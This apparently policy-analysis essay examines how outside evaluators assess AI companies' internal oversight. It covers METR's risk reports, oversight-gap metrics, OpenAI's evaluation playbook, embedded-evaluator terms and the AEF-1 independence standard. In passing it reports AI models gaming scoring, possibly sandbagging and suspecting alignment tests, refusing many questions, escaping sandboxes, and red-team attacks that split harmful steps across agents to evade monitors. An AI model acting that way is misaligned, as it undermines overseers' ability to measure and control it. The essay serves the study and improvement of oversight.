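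METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already explained why testing a model only at release is insufficient. Manufacturers crash-test cars before selling them because the main danger begins when customers start driving, but an AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Before a release test is run, someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could sabotage research when staff use it as an agent, perhaps even during training.

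METR still considers such tests necessary, because they can prevent harm by outside users. But it wanted companies to test models before widespread internal use, invest more in security and internal monitoring, and tell the public how they make decisions about risk. The Frontier Risk Report addressed internal use. METR assessed companies instead of particular models, and designed the exercise so that evaluators could repeat it periodically, regardless of when models were released.

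A company can give its agents new permissions, reorganise the team that reviews flags or start using a stronger model at any time, not only when it launches a product. Under this approach, an assessment every few months would eventually cover such changes, while a release test might never do so.

The other advantage is that the assessor can draw conclusions about the company as a whole. Even if an evaluator finds that a newly released model is too weak to evade monitoring, the company may already be using a stronger one internally. METR removed much of this uncertainty by asking for each company's most capable internal models. METR says its broad analysis and deep access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that its previous projects had needed.

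Assessments done at regular intervals can quickly go out of date when AI changes this fast. METR published in May, two months after the window closed, and warned that the situation would soon change. A sensible schedule would probably keep the release tests and combine regular assessments with extra ones after certain events, such as a large increase in what agents can do without approval.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its second listed risk assessment, from August to October, was narrower and examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes 11 weeks of work in which a small team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. This suggests that answering even one question about one company takes considerable effort.

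### The oversight gap

A company that wants to track its oversight between assessments needs figures it can collect itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies that use AI to do AI research, and most relate to oversight.

They define oversight demand as the amount of oversight that the research process needs. Oversight capacity is the company's ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight that actually takes place:

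oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues leave capacity out of this formula because a company can have capacity and not use it. For example, twenty trained reviewers contribute nothing to oversight in a month when their manager has moved them all to a product launch.

The formula is a conceptual tool that cannot yet be used for calculation, because demand and achievement have no common unit. People also disagree about how much oversight is worth its cost. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on whether demand is rising or falling, without trying to quantify its level.

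Automating research could widen or narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept. Agents may also free researchers to spend more time on oversight. But agents produce far more work to check. Researchers who no longer write the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes in it, and a company may decide it needs fewer researchers.

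These are the metrics most relevant to oversight, starting with those that a company could collect soonest:

| Metric | What it tracks | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| List of actions AI may take, with the human approval each needs | Demand | Little; teams have to keep it up to date |
| Survey of AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Demand and oversight achieved | Little; the company has to define "high-stakes" |
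| Number of AI researchers and their performance | Capacity and oversight achieved | Little; companies have most of the data |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Demand | Many companies run them, but not in realistic research settings |
| Time researchers spend on oversight | Oversight achieved | Tracking software and employees' privacy |
| Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Demand | An agreed definition and a way to detect them |
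| Staged attacks on the company's oversight systems | Capacity | A safe copy of the company's working environment |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of oversight | The gap itself | A system to label and follow up each piece of work |

A company could start on the first three rows now. Chan and colleagues also consider time tracking one of the most feasible places to start, although someone still has to build and introduce the software.

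The easy metrics are the least informative about whether oversight works. A permission list shows which actions a person must approve, but that person may approve everything without reading it. If researchers spend fewer hours on oversight, they may be neglecting it or using better tools. Incident counts can rise because agents behave worse or because the monitors improve.

The defect metric is the most informative, and Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort. Suppose a company tracks 1,000 AI-written code changes that staff reviewed carefully and 1,000 that nobody reviewed. It later finds defects in 20 of the reviewed changes and 60 of the unreviewed ones, so review appears to prevent two thirds of defects. If a year later it finds defects in 40 of every 1,000 reviewed changes, and reviewers are taking the same care, the work probably needs more oversight than before.

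This comparison is fair only if the two groups were similar to begin with. Staff are likely to give the riskiest changes the most careful review, which would make review look less effective than it is. The company could solve this by choosing at random which low-risk changes to review. It would still have to wait for defects to surface, and it would miss any that nobody finds.

Some evidence suggests that demand is already rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the exercise that Lorica describes, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate is loose, and Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis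 includes other companies' models. Faster progress also doesn't necessarily mean more work to review. But if both are increasing, a company that keeps the same number of reviewers will fall behind, and its monitoring scores won't show it.

Companies may not want to publish all of this. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. These totals would help a government see a trend, but a customer would learn nothing from them about any particular company.

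### Company answers, judgement and comparison

The main objection to assessing a company's whole oversight operation is that the result depends heavily on what the company tells the assessor and how the assessor interprets it. Two assessors could look at the same monitoring system and disagree about whether an agent could get past it. Other people can at least rerun a benchmark.

METR's own account of its pilot contains a good deal of evidence for the objection. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave without public notice, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. Companies could also have their non-public information removed or made anonymous, and METR mentioned this explicitly only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

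METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies also influenced smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. One reader's comment under METR's summary, that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation", seems a fair description of the pilot.

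The lack of comparisons between companies in METR's report is a serious limitation for anyone who wants a common standard. METR had non-public information about monitoring at four companies, but a reader can't use the report to decide whether Google monitors its agents better than Meta does. UK AISI's tests, by contrast, let a reader compare Astra with Sol.

METR replies that it stands by its conclusions despite these pressures, and that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It also notes that the companies could not veto the report. It considers the exercise a large step towards a method that others could repeat, and says later assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has since divided the subject into separate questions about alignment, control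 and the acceleration of research. The control question is whether a company's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. Narrower questions should make it easier to see where two assessors disagree.

Cotra (2026) gives a more fundamental reply in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in her own name. She argues that companies' claims about loss of control are not yet precise enough for anyone to verify, so evaluators have to use judgement for now and it would be premature to demand a clear pass or fail. She thinks evaluators should investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much evidence as they can. Readers could then reach their own conclusions and tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

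This answer is convincing when the evidence is public. In METR's autumn assessment, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep information from other AI developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and indicate where it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers still had to trust its judgement on the points where Cotra would want them to check it.

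Technical tests also involve judgement, as shown by the threefold difference between OpenAI's and UK AISI's figures for Sol's control over its reasoning. But they usually come with a description of the method, so other people can look for the cause of a difference. Companies could make their own assessments easier to check by separating facts from verdicts. Each could report its coverage and the systems it counted, its typical review time, who can disable monitoring, and how often anyone did so. An evaluator with access to the logs could check these figures without first judging how likely a rogue deployment is.

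## The case for evaluation arranged by the developer

An evaluator can check a company's monitoring logs only if the company grants access. Developers currently decide which evaluators get access and negotiate the terms, and they have a reasonable case for doing so.

Part of the case for letting developers arrange evaluations is that they know their own systems well. In an August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, says that outside assessment can therefore complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. This knowledge matters a good deal for oversight because the engineer who built a monitor may know that it skips very long transcripts, while an outsider could easily spend a week finding that out.

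Developers also have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to show this material to a few evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. A full public description of a monitor, for example, would be a fairly good guide to evading it.

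Companies can also move faster than most legislatures could. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access, and by 15 October a team from METR had started work.

They can also change the method when models change. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated the model as a chatbot, asking it a question and judging the answer. A binding standard written in that period might still require testers to grade single replies, even though models now also act as agents that run commands on company servers.

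Speed and flexibility are reasons to have developers arrange evaluations now, but they will weaken as methods settle. Inside knowledge and confidentiality will matter under any arrangement, including one run by a government.

### Three jobs for an outside assessor

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessment into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. A developer might claim that its monitor catches 90% of agents' attempts to switch off security software, because it caught 90 of 100 staged attempts.

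In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's work by rerunning tests, reviewing the method or following the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. The assessor might discover that engineers had tuned the monitor on 40 of the 100 attempts and that it then caught all 40. It caught 50 of the other 60, so the fairer figure is 83%. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a real example, and it relied solely on the company's internal report. The Forum acknowledges that such documents describe the intended design and may differ from what is running. An assessor who reads only documents could therefore approve a monitor that has been switched off.

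In robustness work, the assessor tests the claim with its own methods. It might write 50 new attacks that split the harmful steps between two agents, and find that the monitor catches only 40% of them. The three-week stress tests of monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, described in the previous section, were robustness work. Results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and the Forum warns that even expert teams can miss the most dangerous attacks.

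Supplementation means giving the developer expertise it lacks. If a developer's AI agents help run a biology laboratory, the developer might hire biologists to write test cases in which an agent subtly alters an experiment. This could improve the monitor a lot, but people outside the company would still have no independent assessment of the 90% figure. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the American and British government institutes with concrete improvements to the company's systems, following their work on capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse.

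The Forum leaves the choice between these exercises to developers, who could truthfully describe any of them as a third-party assessment. Its report describes what member companies do or have considered doing, "where appropriate", and suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous capability thresholds. It recommends giving assessors the minimum information necessary. It also says that open-ended assessments can involve a company's own staff, if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. Such staff may do excellent work, but calling it third-party assessment would make the term too broad to be useful.

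### OpenAI's playbook

In May 2026, OpenAI published its playbook for evaluators who test capabilities and safeguards. The playbook starts from the premise that a result describes a model together with its harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software that let the model carry out a task. A model might finish a long task only if its harness retries failed actions.

The right harness depends on the claim:

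| Claim | Recommended setup |
|---|---|
| The model can do this task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget |
| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set of them |
| A safeguard withstands attack | The strongest credible attack for the kind of adversary in question |

The token budget can matter as much as the harness. In one set of UK AISI cyber tests that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. A score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do, and OpenAI wants reports to state this.

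OpenAI then lists ways a score can mislead. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 when human reviewers stopped counting successes obtained that way. A model may also refuse tasks or know the answers from its training data, and some tasks are broken.

A model may also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by telling it, in effect, that high scores could lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control runs. The result is reassuring, but less so than if the model had not suspected a test.

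OpenAI wants future standards to require evaluators to disclose:

- the claim and the tasks
- the exact system, including its tools, reasoning setting, harness and safeguards
- the budget and number of attempts
- how they drew out the behaviour
- how they checked the result, and how confirmed problems changed the score

Most of this would apply directly to oversight. OpenAI counts monitors as safeguards, so a report on a monitor should describe the attack, the effort behind it and the monitor's configuration.

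OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a successful attack when an attacker can try repeatedly, but this measure needs adapting for agents inside a company. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average, which a criminal might be willing to pay. But if the monitor flags each failed attempt by a company's agent, staff should stop the agent after the first one, so the more relevant figure is its 2% chance of succeeding before any alarm. That figure assumes that staff respond, and the playbook offers no way to measure whether they do.

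The larger gap is that OpenAI, as it writes in a footnote, does not try to resolve how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or a model's propensity to misbehave. An evaluator could use the playbook to test whether a monitor catches an agent that attacks when instructed to. The playbook is much less useful for finding out how often an agent would attack unprompted, or how it would then hide what it was doing.

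OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent, and gives them guidance on how to get the best performance. This is sensible because customers use Codex and a poor harness would make a capable model look weak, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over how outsiders test its models. As a basis for a standard, the playbook is incomplete because it covers testing methods but sets no conditions for who chooses the evaluator, who pays or who may publish.

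### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their internal safety and misalignment evaluations on each other's models (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind. It supports the case for evaluation arranged by developers because the testers already had the expertise and did not have to wait for a new institution.

Anthropic's tests placed models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over long conversations. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4. A company probably hasn't rigged a test if it publishes a result in which a competitor's model beats its own.

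But the exercise did not produce a common scale. Each company used its own scenarios and scoring, so readers could not directly compare a model's result from one company with its result from the other. Anthropic said that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team could explore them all. Sharing findings helps to identify behaviour that one team would have missed, but it does not show which of two models is safer overall.

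Refusals show how easily a ranking can change. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in its tests for false statements. Here is a made-up example with 100 questions:

| | Cautious model | Willing model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 70 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 30 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 15% | 30% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 50% | 30% |

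The cautious model does better on one measure and worse on the other, so two honest developers could test the same pair of models, choose different denominators and announce opposite results. The same issue arose in UK AISI's sandbox tests, where Mythos 5.2's escape rate looked very different with refusals included.

The companies also tested only each other's models, not their oversight operations, so neither learned from the results whether the other's staff read their alerts. A company is unlikely to let a direct competitor find that out, which is one reason to bring in outsiders that don't build rival models.

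### The terms of autumn 2026

Both companies did this on a larger scale in 2026. Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreements with four evaluators. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

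| | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other evaluators | OpenAI's four evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments | For Accenture: attacks on new models, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards | Agreed with each evaluator |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Less than METR's | Within the agreed scope |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies | Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes no money from AI companies |
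| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | More limited than METR's | Yes, independently |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Tighter limits on publishing | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Continued access depends on | Anthropic's consent | Anthropic's consent | OpenAI's consent |

Anthropic also supplies the METR team with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Even with full access, the six-person team could produce findings that nobody else can reproduce or compare.

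Evaluators are funded in very different ways. METR relies on donations, refuses gifts from employees of leading AI companies, and discloses that it uses a significant amount of free tokens from developers. Those tokens are a form of support, though an evaluator would need access to the models no matter who paid for it.

Accenture's position is more awkward. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet.

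Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets the financial test. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But the team doing the evaluations could still depend entirely on the contract, and its managers would know who else at Accenture relies on Claude.

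### What the terms secure

The right to publish without a veto is a real gain. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, presented it as central to the October announcement, and METR soon published a judgement that Anthropic might have preferred to leave out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

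METR could judge this partly because it had read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It considered a figure above two plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

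An evaluator with only the public report could not have found this. The finding is the best evidence so far for the developers' approach, because a voluntary arrangement gave an outsider enough access to correct the company's public account, and the correction was published.

The redaction terms are less reassuring. For METR's companion assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, the company had a broad right to redact any non-public information, and the redactions covered most of the key evidence. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR began this work before the October announcement, so later reports may contain more.

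In the October misalignment review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, yet the company redacted nothing and the review's conclusions did not change. That review was lightweight and drew only on the company's report. The assessment with much deeper access had far more of its evidence withheld from the public.

Giving an evaluator broader access does not always leave the public better informed, because the evaluator also sees more that the company wants to hide. A reporting standard could require the company to give a reason for each redaction and the evaluator to state which conclusions rest on the redacted material. METR already does much of what this standard would require of evaluators.

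Delays requested by the company are another weak point, because monitoring results quickly become less useful. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date it was assessing. A further two-month delay could easily push such a report past the release of the next model. Any agreement that allows delays should limit their length and let the evaluator disclose that the company asked for a delay.

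### What stays with the company

A company that controls the scope of an evaluation can strongly influence its findings without censoring the report. Suppose the company lets an evaluator attack its monitor but keeps the records of staff responses out of scope. The evaluator can publish an honest report in full and still miss the stage where most of the undetected or unstopped harmful runs get through, as in the earlier example of a company that stops 72% of problems. An evaluator should therefore publish the agreed scope, along with anything relevant that it asked for and did not get.

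METR is the only organisation on both companies' lists, so it is well placed to ask Anthropic and OpenAI the same questions about coverage, detection and response. Whether it could publish the answers side by side would depend on what each company redacted. Both companies would also have to trust METR not to share their secrets with the other.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Writing in September, before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges argued that METR had too few staff and was too close to the company socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

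The staffing concern may become less serious, because METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Donor funding also means that METR would survive losing Anthropic's cooperation, but it would lose its access and could no longer do this kind of work. Bank supervisors do not face this risk, because a bank cannot end their access over a report it disliked.

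Gyges is right on this point, and the October terms do not resolve the objection. They protect what METR may say about work it has done, but leave Anthropic free to decide whether METR does any more. The same is true of OpenAI's agreements. Both companies have publicly pledged to use outside evaluators, so ending an arrangement after a critical report would be embarrassing. That is a weaker constraint if the company can let an agreement expire, narrow the next one or bring in a friendlier evaluator.

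A right to publish also doesn't give an evaluator any say in how the developer responds. In its 2024 statement, METR said it didn't call its early work an audit partly because there was no formal agreement that its findings would affect a release. If an embedded evaluator found that a monitor missed half of all staged attacks, the evaluator could tell the public, but the developer would still decide whether to keep its agents running.

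## The case for common conditions that every evaluator must meet

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The value of that pledge depends on who counts as independent. A company that defines independence for itself can easily choose a definition that its preferred evaluator already meets.

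Supporters of common conditions want to define independent evaluation in advance, publish the definition and apply it to every evaluation. Suppose a developer wants an outsider to test its monitoring but insists on the right to block the report. If one evaluator refuses and a rival accepts, the rival gets the work, and the public hears only that an independent evaluator found no serious problems. If a published minimum standard ruled out such a veto, the rival could still take the job but could not claim to have met the standard. The other evaluator would also find it easier to refuse, because it could point the developer to a rule for the whole field.

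This works only if a developer's customers or regulators care about the claim. If they never ask about the standard, the developer loses nothing by hiring the rival.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page. METR staff also contributed to the standard, which covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators therefore helped write their own rules. They know the work better than almost anyone else, but they also had a reason to be lenient about ties that they have themselves.

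Much of the public argument about AEF-1 concerns two of its sections, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes and criticises in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. Section 2.2 requires that the system provider, the company whose AI is under evaluation, exercised no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Numbered questions under section 2.4 deal with particular ties, such as shareholdings and second jobs, some of which only need to be disclosed. For example, if a competitor of the system provider owns part of the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose the stake but can still carry out the evaluation.

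The remaining subjects are access (what an evaluator can see) and transparency (what it can tell the public). A checklist near the end of the document lists the conditions as questions, and evaluators publish their answers with their findings.

METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic is a useful example. The table lists METR's own statements alongside details from Lorica and one checklist answer that Bak-Coleman reports.

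| Subject | The assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Payment | METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments; Anthropic and other companies have given it access and tokens |
| Staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor | "No" on the checklist; one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic |
| Access | Internal performance data, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews, but no unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models |
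| Publication | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could reveal that it had done so, and whether findings depended significantly on the redacted material |

A reader can learn a lot from these lines about the conditions of the work, but not whether METR's estimate of the speedup is any good. An evaluator could meet every condition in AEF-1 and still run a badly designed test, so a standard for measuring oversight would also need rules on method.

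Three organisations had started using AEF-1 by September 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites Transluce's evaluation of how models behave around mental health, METR's Frontier Risk Report and SecureBio's principles. All three organisations are nonprofits. Any rule about independence is harder to apply to Accenture and Goodfire, the commercial evaluators that have since signed up with developers.

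### What the open letter adds

That document is an open letter that the Forum published on 18 September 2026, after several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it at first, and Transluce later counted over 200. The signatories, who all signed in a personal capacity, include Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about much else in AI.

The signatories want every frontier AI company to let embedded evaluators examine its systems, its serious incidents and its practices, explicitly including oversight. They set five minimum conditions:

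| Condition | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Independence | Frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it; no payment depends on the findings; the evaluator has full editorial control |
| Different viewpoints | Several evaluators with relevant expertise, who may publish where they disagree with each other or with company staff |
| Transparency | Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms; redactions are limited in time and purpose; evaluators can speak directly to the board |
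| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report |
| Access | The same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and private conversations with relevant employees |

The access condition is well drafted because evaluators can check it by comparing their access with that of the company's own safety staff. If those staff can open the queue of monitor alerts, the evaluator should be able to open it too. A list of required documents would go out of date whenever the company changed its software.

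Evaluators' contact with the board could matter a great deal for oversight. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw in a monitor may need months to agree on redactions and publish, but could tell the directors the same day. The directors have the power to restrict the agents while engineers fix the monitor.

The letter's independence requirements are stricter than AEF-1's on ownership, because they bar any frontier AI company, including a competitor of the one being evaluated, from owning the evaluator. They are looser than METR's policy on payment, since evaluators may take a company's money if the payment doesn't depend on what they find, whereas METR refuses payment altogether.

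Accenture would have trouble complying with the ban on "other significant commercial business" because it uses Claude Code heavily and plans to invest alongside Anthropic. Accenture might reply that its evaluation team is separate from the rest of the firm, but the letter has no rule on whether that separation would be enough.

The letter's limits on redaction might have made less difference than it appears. Companies could remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic said it made its redactions in METR's November assessment to keep information from other AI developers. That reason would probably count as protecting intellectual property, so Anthropic could have removed the same evidence under the letter's terms.

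The letter uses words such as "significant" and "reasonable", which people could interpret very differently, and it appoints no one to settle disputes. The signatories accept these limits. They write that their list is incomplete, that such conditions should increasingly be codified and enforced, and that embedded evaluators should complement wider public transparency and access for other researchers.

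### One network of funders and staff

Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's members are poorly placed to define independence. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced links between AI companies, their investors, charities and the Forum's twelve member organisations. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move between all of them. He makes exceptions for a few members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

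One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at Longview Philanthropy, a funder that Bak-Coleman places within effective altruism. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

Some of these links are more worrying than others. Hedley used to work at a company that evaluators now examine. The link between METR and Transluce connects two evaluators, so it might make them slow to criticise each other's work, but it gives no AI company any influence. A diagram that draws both links as lines makes the network look more uniform than it is. Bak-Coleman describes his diagram as far from exhaustive and writes that he used AI extensively to help make it.

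His stronger argument is based on METR's own test. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed. They then consider whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published all of it. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies are BP and Shell, and that a charity called Carboniferous Giving funds an evaluator called Cleaner Futures. Most people would trust that evaluator less, even if its staff were honest.

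He expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold their shares. He replies that he objects to the structure and how the public will see it, not to anyone's intentions. That is a fair basis for criticising a standard, since a standard is meant to let strangers trust a result. His examples therefore identify conflicts of interest but do not establish that any finding was biased.

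People involved with AEF-1 responded to the first post by pointing him to the standard. He read it and published the second post on 3 December. He complains that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one. He also notes that roughly a third of its 39 references are to the authors' own work, and that it does not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest. The page count proves little, but the missing literature is a better complaint, because biomedical researchers have long dealt with industry influence and AEF-1 could have copied their rules.

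### Jobs before and after an evaluation

AEF-1's checklist includes a question on whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the provider last month can truthfully answer no, as can someone who has just finished a consulting contract with it or has an unanswered job offer from it.

Bak-Coleman gives an example of each kind of tie:

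- One evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and has a credit under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent employment.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and appears as a contributor in the safety document for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.

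The Anthropic case is less damning than it sounds, because METR disclosed the job talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. METR's "No" was also accurate, since talking about a job is different from having one. The checklist failed to bring out the talks, but METR's candour made up for that. Another evaluator could give the same answer and not disclose the talks. That would arguably breach the general duty in section 2.4, but no specific question would prompt anyone to notice.

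Scientific journals deal with this by looking back over a fixed period. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts competing interests that occurred within the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman notes that *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, also has authors report recent interests.

If AEF-1 had used the *PNAS* period, METR would have had to disclose jobs going back to May 2022 in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Those would include Cunningham's job and Beth Barnes's, since she left OpenAI in the summer of 2022. Almost every evaluation in a field this small would have something to disclose, but that is not a good reason to leave the question out. A disclosure takes one sentence, and readers would soon learn to distinguish a job three years ago from one three months ago. A ban on former employees would do far more harm, because people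 who know how a developer's monitoring works have often worked for a developer.

Clinical guideline panels have a useful rule that is stricter than disclosure but less strict than a ban. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panelist with a relevant commercial tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator could similarly let a former employee of the company explain how its systems work, while colleagues decide what the evidence shows and which redactions to dispute.

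Talks about a future job deserve stricter treatment than past jobs, because a prospective employer can still raise or withdraw its offer after seeing a draft, while a former one cannot take back salary it has already paid. The simplest rule would be that anyone who starts talking to the company about a job stops working on the evaluation.

### Competitors as owners

Section 2.2 covers control by the company under evaluation, but not control by its competitors. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic while Anthropic controls one that assesses OpenAI, and neither arrangement would breach that section. The evaluators would have to disclose any shareholdings, but they could still meet the standard.

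An evaluator that depends on the company it examines has a reason to be lenient. Dependence on a competitor would probably push its findings the other way, and could also give it a reason to pass on what it learns. The heart associations account for this by treating a tie to a company as relevant if that company's drug or device competes with one that the guideline discusses.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements establish the investment and the agreement, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire.

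Disclosure may be the right result here. The investment was public when OpenAI chose Goodfire, and OpenAI has more to lose than anyone if secrets leak to Anthropic. A 1% stake with no board seat would be very different from a 30% stake with one. But neither AEF-1's section on control nor the open letter's ban on ownership sets a threshold, so two evaluators with identical shareholders could reach different conclusions about whether they comply.

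### Relatives, friends and donors

Bak-Coleman illustrates the other gaps with a story about the rag dolls Raggedy Ann and Andy. They start an AI company, and their father invests in it. Andy gives his shares to his sister, leaves and starts an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating his old company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary. Andy also worries that a harsh report would mean no further invitations, so he writes a kind one. In Bak-Coleman's reading, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

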